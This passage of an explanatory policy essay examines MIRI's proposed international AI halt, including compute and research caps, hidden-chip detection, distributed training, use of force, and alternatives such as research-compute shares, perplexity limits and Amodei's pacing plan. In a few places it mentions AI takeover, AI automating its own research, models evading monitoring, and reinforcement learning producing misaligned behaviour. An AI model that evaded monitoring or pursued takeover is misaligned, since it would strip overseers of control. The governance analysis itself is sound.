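The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June, knowing that this would bring more of its own models under regulation.

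McCandlish was discussing a threshold for oversight, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the same use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They think regulators should use compute to select models for closer scrutiny, but not as the sole basis for forbidding them. Errors then do less harm, because a harmless model above the threshold goes through an unnecessary evaluation, and regulators can use other tests to look for dangerous models below it. MIRI can't rely on later tests in the same way, because it wants to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

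### Why MIRI would restrict research as well

To keep capabilities from rising under fixed caps, MIRI proposes lowering the caps over time and banning research that gets more capability from the same compute. Lowering the caps alone would not be enough for long, because they would eventually cover ordinary computers. MIRI doubts that governments could monitor those and thinks it would be wrong to try.

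Steady progress is also easier to handle, since inspectors would see it coming, but some advances arrive all at once. The 2024 study estimates that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A comparable advance in post-training or inference could undermine the agreement with little warning. MIRI also worries about a different approach to AI that needs far less compute than current methods, in which case a FLOP limit might hardly matter.

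In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Researchers can't unlearn a better training method, so a later halt would start from a worse position.

### Do better methods need large runs?

A cap might slow algorithmic progress without banning any ideas. Many improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save little compute on small runs and much more on large ones. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In his example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each word, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25.

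Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 10^22 FLOP, roughly the scale of notable models in 2023, they estimate a 352-fold saving. Most of the other changes they tested gave a small saving that was about the same at every size.

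One study attributes 88% of the algorithmic progress it could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more at larger scales. The study concludes that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers would gain less from each improvement and might overlook some altogether, because an idea that helps only on large runs can look useless on a small one.

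This is the best argument that a cap would partly protect itself, but it rests on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the study had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. The study also left out reinforcement learning and everything else labs have discovered since 2023.

Davidson thinks the effect is small in practice. He was asking whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. Like the success of a cap, that depends on how much methods improve when compute stays constant. He guesses that AI companies compare each new model with one trained only months earlier, so growth in compute inflates their estimates only a little. In his made-up example, holding compute fixed reduces the yearly gain from about 3x to 2.5x. At 2.5x a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fit under MIRI's cap after five years instead of 4.2.

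MIRI had already studied how much compute researchers need to find better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps.

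About half of the innovations Barnett studied would still have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half would have been possible under a hardware limit of eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations used almost no training compute, typically because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

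MIRI's draft is more permissive than either of the caps Barnett tested. It allows sixteen H100s outside monitored sites, and GPT-2's training used far less than the 10^22 FLOP at which oversight would begin. Barnett's FLOP cap also applied to all the experiments behind an innovation combined, while the draft's thresholds apply to each run separately.

His count may understate or overstate how much compute innovation needs. He included only successful, published experiments, so he missed the failures, the later tests at full scale and the work that labs keep secret. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly and look for ideas that take little of it to test. The count also treats every innovation as equally important. Compute requirements were rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median innovation among those that need significant training compute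 would require 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level would begin to constrain research.

The Transformer shows how the two studies fit together. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and one machine with eight GPUs, so MIRI's limits would not have stopped them. Most of the benefit came later, from much larger runs. But a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed runs well beyond the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the 352-fold saving. Scale dependence would probably keep MIRI's cap effective for longer, but not for the decades MIRI has in mind without an effective ban on research.

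### Capability added after pre-training

Some of the largest recent gains in capability came after pre-training. In a summary of Kaplan's figures, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists several models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and by a general capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5.

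A limit on pre-training alone would therefore leave large capability gains unrestricted. MIRI's draft caps post-training separately, but the 10^23 FLOP it permits may still allow large gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved capabilities as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. That equals about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. In 2025 Barnett wrote that post-training generally used much less compute than pre-training, though labs were increasing their spending on it.

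A training cap does not cover inference. A user can let a model reason for longer, or run many copies on the same problem, without changing its parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such methods as a way to improve capabilities after training. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might require a large cluster, which governments would already be monitoring. But the draft lets people keep using existing models, and its inspectors would mainly check for forbidden training. They could see a model become more capable through inference and have no rule that allows them to stop it.

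### Training across many small sites

A developer could also try to avoid the cluster limit by spreading one training run over many small groups of chips. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so eight groups of that size would need three months if they worked together with no loss of efficiency. The 128 chips would cost about $4 million at 2025 prices. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take 200 groups, or 3,200 chips, which would cost about $100 million.

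Real runs would be slower, because connections between sites are much slower than those inside a data centre. Barnett does not estimate how large a distributed run could become. He points out that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient methods of distributed training, and he counts this among the trends that could end governments' ability to restrain AI.

Under the draft, chips that work on one job count as a single cluster wherever they are, so these runs would be illegal. Enforcement would depend on someone noticing them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the cluster limit further, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. He concedes that a competent adversary might evade the internet checks.

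### Existing models and automated research

MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, which is safe only if the halt comes early enough. The halt was meant to come before AI can automate much of AI research, because AI with that ability could find more efficient algorithms and make up for the limits on hardware.

Acting after a model has been trained would be much harder. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The largest open models occupy about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s, the biggest cluster allowed outside monitored sites, have slightly more memory than that, so they could run one. A government also could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted a dangerous model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and developers save many intermediate versions.

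By late 2026, AI was already doing part of AI research. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. The evaluation group METR examined the company's research from the inside and, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that the research had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence was open to several interpretations.

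The figure may be too high, for two reasons. Karthik Tadepalli points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up the work. Tadepalli finds that allowing for this extra compute brings AI's share below half. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different doubt in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), after METR's report appeared. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have benefited later from the same kind of training.

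Neither argument shows that AI contributes nothing, and under Tadepalli's, AI's share is still meaningful. MIRI's condition was already starting to fail by the end of 2026, even though AI had not replaced human researchers. A halt at that point would have left people with models that could help them find better methods. To prevent them from doing so, governments would have to monitor inference for AI research, the more intrusive control that MIRI hoped an early halt would avoid.

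Tadepalli's argument does suggest another way to slow such research, which is to limit the total compute that a lab spends on experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Taken literally, cutting research compute to a hundredth would slow progress about eightfold, and a lab would need more than forty times as much labour, human or artificial, to make up for it, though this is a large extrapolation from a simple formula. MIRI's thresholds don't limit that total. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete some 30,000 training runs a year, each just below 10^22 FLOP, and none would need approval. Under the draft, only the ban on research would make those experiments illegal.

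## Enforcement, costs and the alternatives to a halt

A halt would fail if someone trained a dangerous model on chips that inspectors never found. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: making the owners of monitored chips follow the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They conclude that as the limit on compute falls, finding undeclared chips will become intractable before the other two tasks do.

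### Finding hidden chips

Monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips would cost more under a lower limit but would remain possible. If inspectors could not tell what a monitored site was doing, they could cut its power. Few factories make AI chips, so governments could stop production altogether if tracking failed. If tracking worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement.

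Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they concentrate on declared sites. Their comparison lists eight methods for finding hidden sites. Aguirre's plan and the Pause Button paper include none of these methods. MIRI's draft includes six, among them satellite images, electricity records and protection for whistleblowers.

Epoch AI's researchers traced most frontier AI chips to an owner but located facilities holding only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Governments could probably do better, since Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources.

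Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. That threshold is based on one open-source classifier, which recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more of them. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

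The table lists these findings alongside the time each cluster would need for a forbidden run, under the assumptions in MIRI's draft. The satellite column is for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Can satellites find the site? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | Doubtful | 12 days | 3.2 years |
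| 100 | No | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | No | 2 years | 200 years |

The smallest site that satellites reliably find is about 600 times the size of MIRI's 16-chip limit. To find clusters in between, MIRI relies on sales records, inspections and whistleblowers. These methods might work well against a company with hundreds of employees, but a smaller site leaves fewer records and has fewer people who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

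An undetected cluster of 100 chips would not defeat the halt immediately. MIRI set its ban at 10^24 FLOP to leave a margin, and if a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP, those chips would take 32 years to train it. But the margin shrinks as training methods improve. If they become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the same model would need only 10^24 FLOP after about two and a half years, and the cluster could train it in four months. Detection therefore looks adequate for the first few years of a halt and poor after that, unless governments also slow the research.

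Koopmanschap and Barten look only at technical feasibility. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what happens after someone finds a violation.

### Countries that do not join

Many critics object that a halt would hand the lead to whoever stayed outside it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that this is a serious danger, since the countries that raced ahead would be the reckless ones, and a single project outside the agreement could make everyone else's sacrifice pointless. It replies that a coalition does not need every country if it controls the chips. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, no outsider could make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips outsiders already owned would wear out or become obsolete.

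To persuade other countries to join, members could offer access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and richer members would pay part of the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new chips and face import bans on their AI services. The research ban would apply to members' citizens abroad, so a researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

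The team concedes that better algorithms developed outside the coalition could eventually cancel its hardware advantage, but expects this to take a country with little compute many years. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives shorter times in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith uses the older estimate of roughly threefold yearly algorithmic progress, under which a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At the sixfold rate, these times fall to about 15 months and two and a half years. Both calculations assume that a small, isolated project could improve its methods as fast as the whole industry does now, which is doubtful.

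Whether countries would want to race depends on what they believe. In an example from Carlsmith, one country thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to race, the first country does better by racing too. But if the rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, and the first country may well prefer to hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint can be stable without outside enforcement. It breaks down if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, because that government would race whatever the other did.

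### The use of force

MIRI's draft agreement would let members use sanctions and, as a last resort, force against a dangerous project. The MIRI team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples. North Korea built a bomb anyway, and the team says a halt could not survive one comparable failure.

Carlsmith thinks even a voluntary agreement may need the threat of attack behind it, in case a member expels the inspectors. Governments might deliberately build approved data centres where others could destroy them. Carlsmith also warns that the more a halt depends on threats, the higher the risk of a war between great powers, which could itself endanger humanity's future. Under a rival idea from Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, countries would restrain each other without a treaty by sabotaging dangerous projects. Carlsmith calls this "dangerously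 unstable", partly because a country might learn to defend itself against sabotage.

Continuing to build AI also carries a risk of war. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if rivals see American AI development as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States, even if AI never gave it the dominance they feared. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

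The threat of force would be most credible against a weak country with a large, visible data centre. Attacking a site in the United States or China would risk nuclear war, and an attacker would have to find a hidden cluster before bombing it.

### Would a halt do more harm than good?

Some critics think a halt would make AI more dangerous once the halt ended. In the meantime, chips could pile up and researchers could find better training methods that nobody was allowed to use at full scale. When the limits were lifted, developers could use all the new chips and methods at once, and capabilities might jump faster than society could adapt. People in the field call this unused potential an overhang. If training methods kept getting three times as efficient each year, then after five years a given amount of compute would do what took about 240 times as much at the start.

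Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang and that rivals could steal the unused methods. But they argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the damage from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and that governments could lift the limits gradually. MIRI's limits on chip production and research would also shrink the overhang, if inspectors could enforce the research ban.

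A ban on algorithmic research also raises the strongest worries about state power. Carlsmith finds chip monitoring somewhat frightening, but thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would be "extremely scary in itself". A halt could also concentrate power once new models needed approval. A national regulator can certify aircraft without building any, but no neutral international body exists to do the same for AI. American and Chinese officials would each expect the other country's inspectors to pass on whatever they learned from a safety review. Governments might end up merging their projects or letting one dominant country decide which models to approve.

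Carlsmith does not treat the risk of concentrating power as decisive, because AI development without limits may also concentrate power in a company or a government. Governments could split oversight between independent bodies and set expiry dates for the new powers, though MIRI's draft has no expiry date.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He warns that not building it would either deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. A treaty that bound China as tightly as the United States would partly address the worry about authoritarian powers. But Carlsmith expects that, in practice, many forms of restraint would reduce or eliminate democracies' lead, and he thinks safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit it.

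A rough estimate of the harm from delay starts with the 60 million or so people who die each year, about 0.75% of the world's 8 billion. Carlsmith supposes that a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and remove a 0.1% yearly risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation. Another year's delay is then worth it if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered only people alive today and used a higher death rate of 2.5%. He found that even a very high initial risk would justify a delay of a few years at most, because the case for waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls.

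Suppose the halt MIRI proposes removed all of the 10% extinction risk that its report assumes. Counting only people alive today, the halt would cause more deaths than it prevented after about 13 years at Carlsmith's death rate, and after four at Bostrom's. If we also count future generations, and the 0.1% yearly risk is the only harm counted against the halt, it could last a century before doing more harm than good. A halt of several decades is therefore hard to defend without a much higher estimate of the danger or great concern for future generations. However, the calculation overstates the loss from a halt, since MIRI would keep existing models in use and allow exemptions for medical AI.

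felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pauses do not add the most time at the capability levels where time is most valuable. It prefers adjustable limits on research compute, with a tax on deploying more capable systems. Carlsmith wants to use the added time for alignment research on real AI systems, much of it done by AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use it to make humans more intelligent, so that people could solve alignment themselves. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it depends on biology.

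MIRI opposes waiting because, as Barnett argues, later models and methods will be harder to contain. Carlsmith takes a position between the two camps. He thinks a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research. But he thinks secret algorithmic research may prevent a halt from lasting decades.

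### Limiting the share of compute that goes to research

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *How to pace the US frontier* with several options for American companies. The most severe is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to run models for customers. A milder version would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety work, with the code and results of that work made public. They also suggest barring companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after its training ends. Their preferred long-term rule would cap risk directly, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, but they admit that assessments of this risk are subjective.

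Lifland and his co-authors argue that the United States could act alone without simply letting China win. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms, so slower American progress would slow them too.

By November, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project had made a more specific proposal, to cap the share of a company's compute that goes into improving capabilities at 15%. In their illustration of an unrestricted company, the share is 64%. Under the cap, companies would use most of the freed compute to serve customers and do safety research. Tadepalli's formula for research progress implies that cutting the share from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the pace of progress if labour stayed the same.

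Companies would record every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean concede that a company determined to cheat could get around this basic procedure, but think that further measures could bring the error down to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15% on capabilities work might be using 21%.

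Unlike a halt, the cap would let companies train models of any size. Because it limits only the share of compute used for research, a company that doubled its stock of chips could double its research compute. Larsen and Dean estimate that starting the cap in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. For the period afterwards, they suggest the AI Futures Project's own Plan A as an alternative to MIRI's agreement. Plan A is a broader package in which countries would jointly control when more capable AI arrives, without MIRI's fixed ban on large training runs.

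### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure in November 2026. Laboratories would agree on a minimum perplexity, another way of expressing pre-training loss, and promise not to train models below it until people had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

A perplexity limit would fix the main weakness of a FLOP cap, at least for pre-training, because a developer who found a more efficient method would still have to stop at the same limit. But inspectors can't determine a model's perplexity by counting chips. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance, and that companies could manipulate the score. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still support the idea if a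 reasonable third party enforces it, preferably with limits on research into better pre-training methods.

The measure also misses most of what OpenAI achieved between 2023 and 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from post-training.

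Anthropic's Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but objected to using this measure alone. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index against o3's 149, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also expects companies to focus more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some of its own recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes Anthropic's further concern that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

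### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can build AI safely if they slow down enough, and proposes legislation based on five principles:

- risk assessments by developers;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators inside the companies, with access like that of employees;
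- a speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors;
- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit would require developers to wait between finishing a new model and using it to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The wait would slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but it would not by itself limit the size of a training run or what a model may eventually be able to do. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

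The law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with this and with Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm even if they obey the law. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that its attempt to lead by example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.
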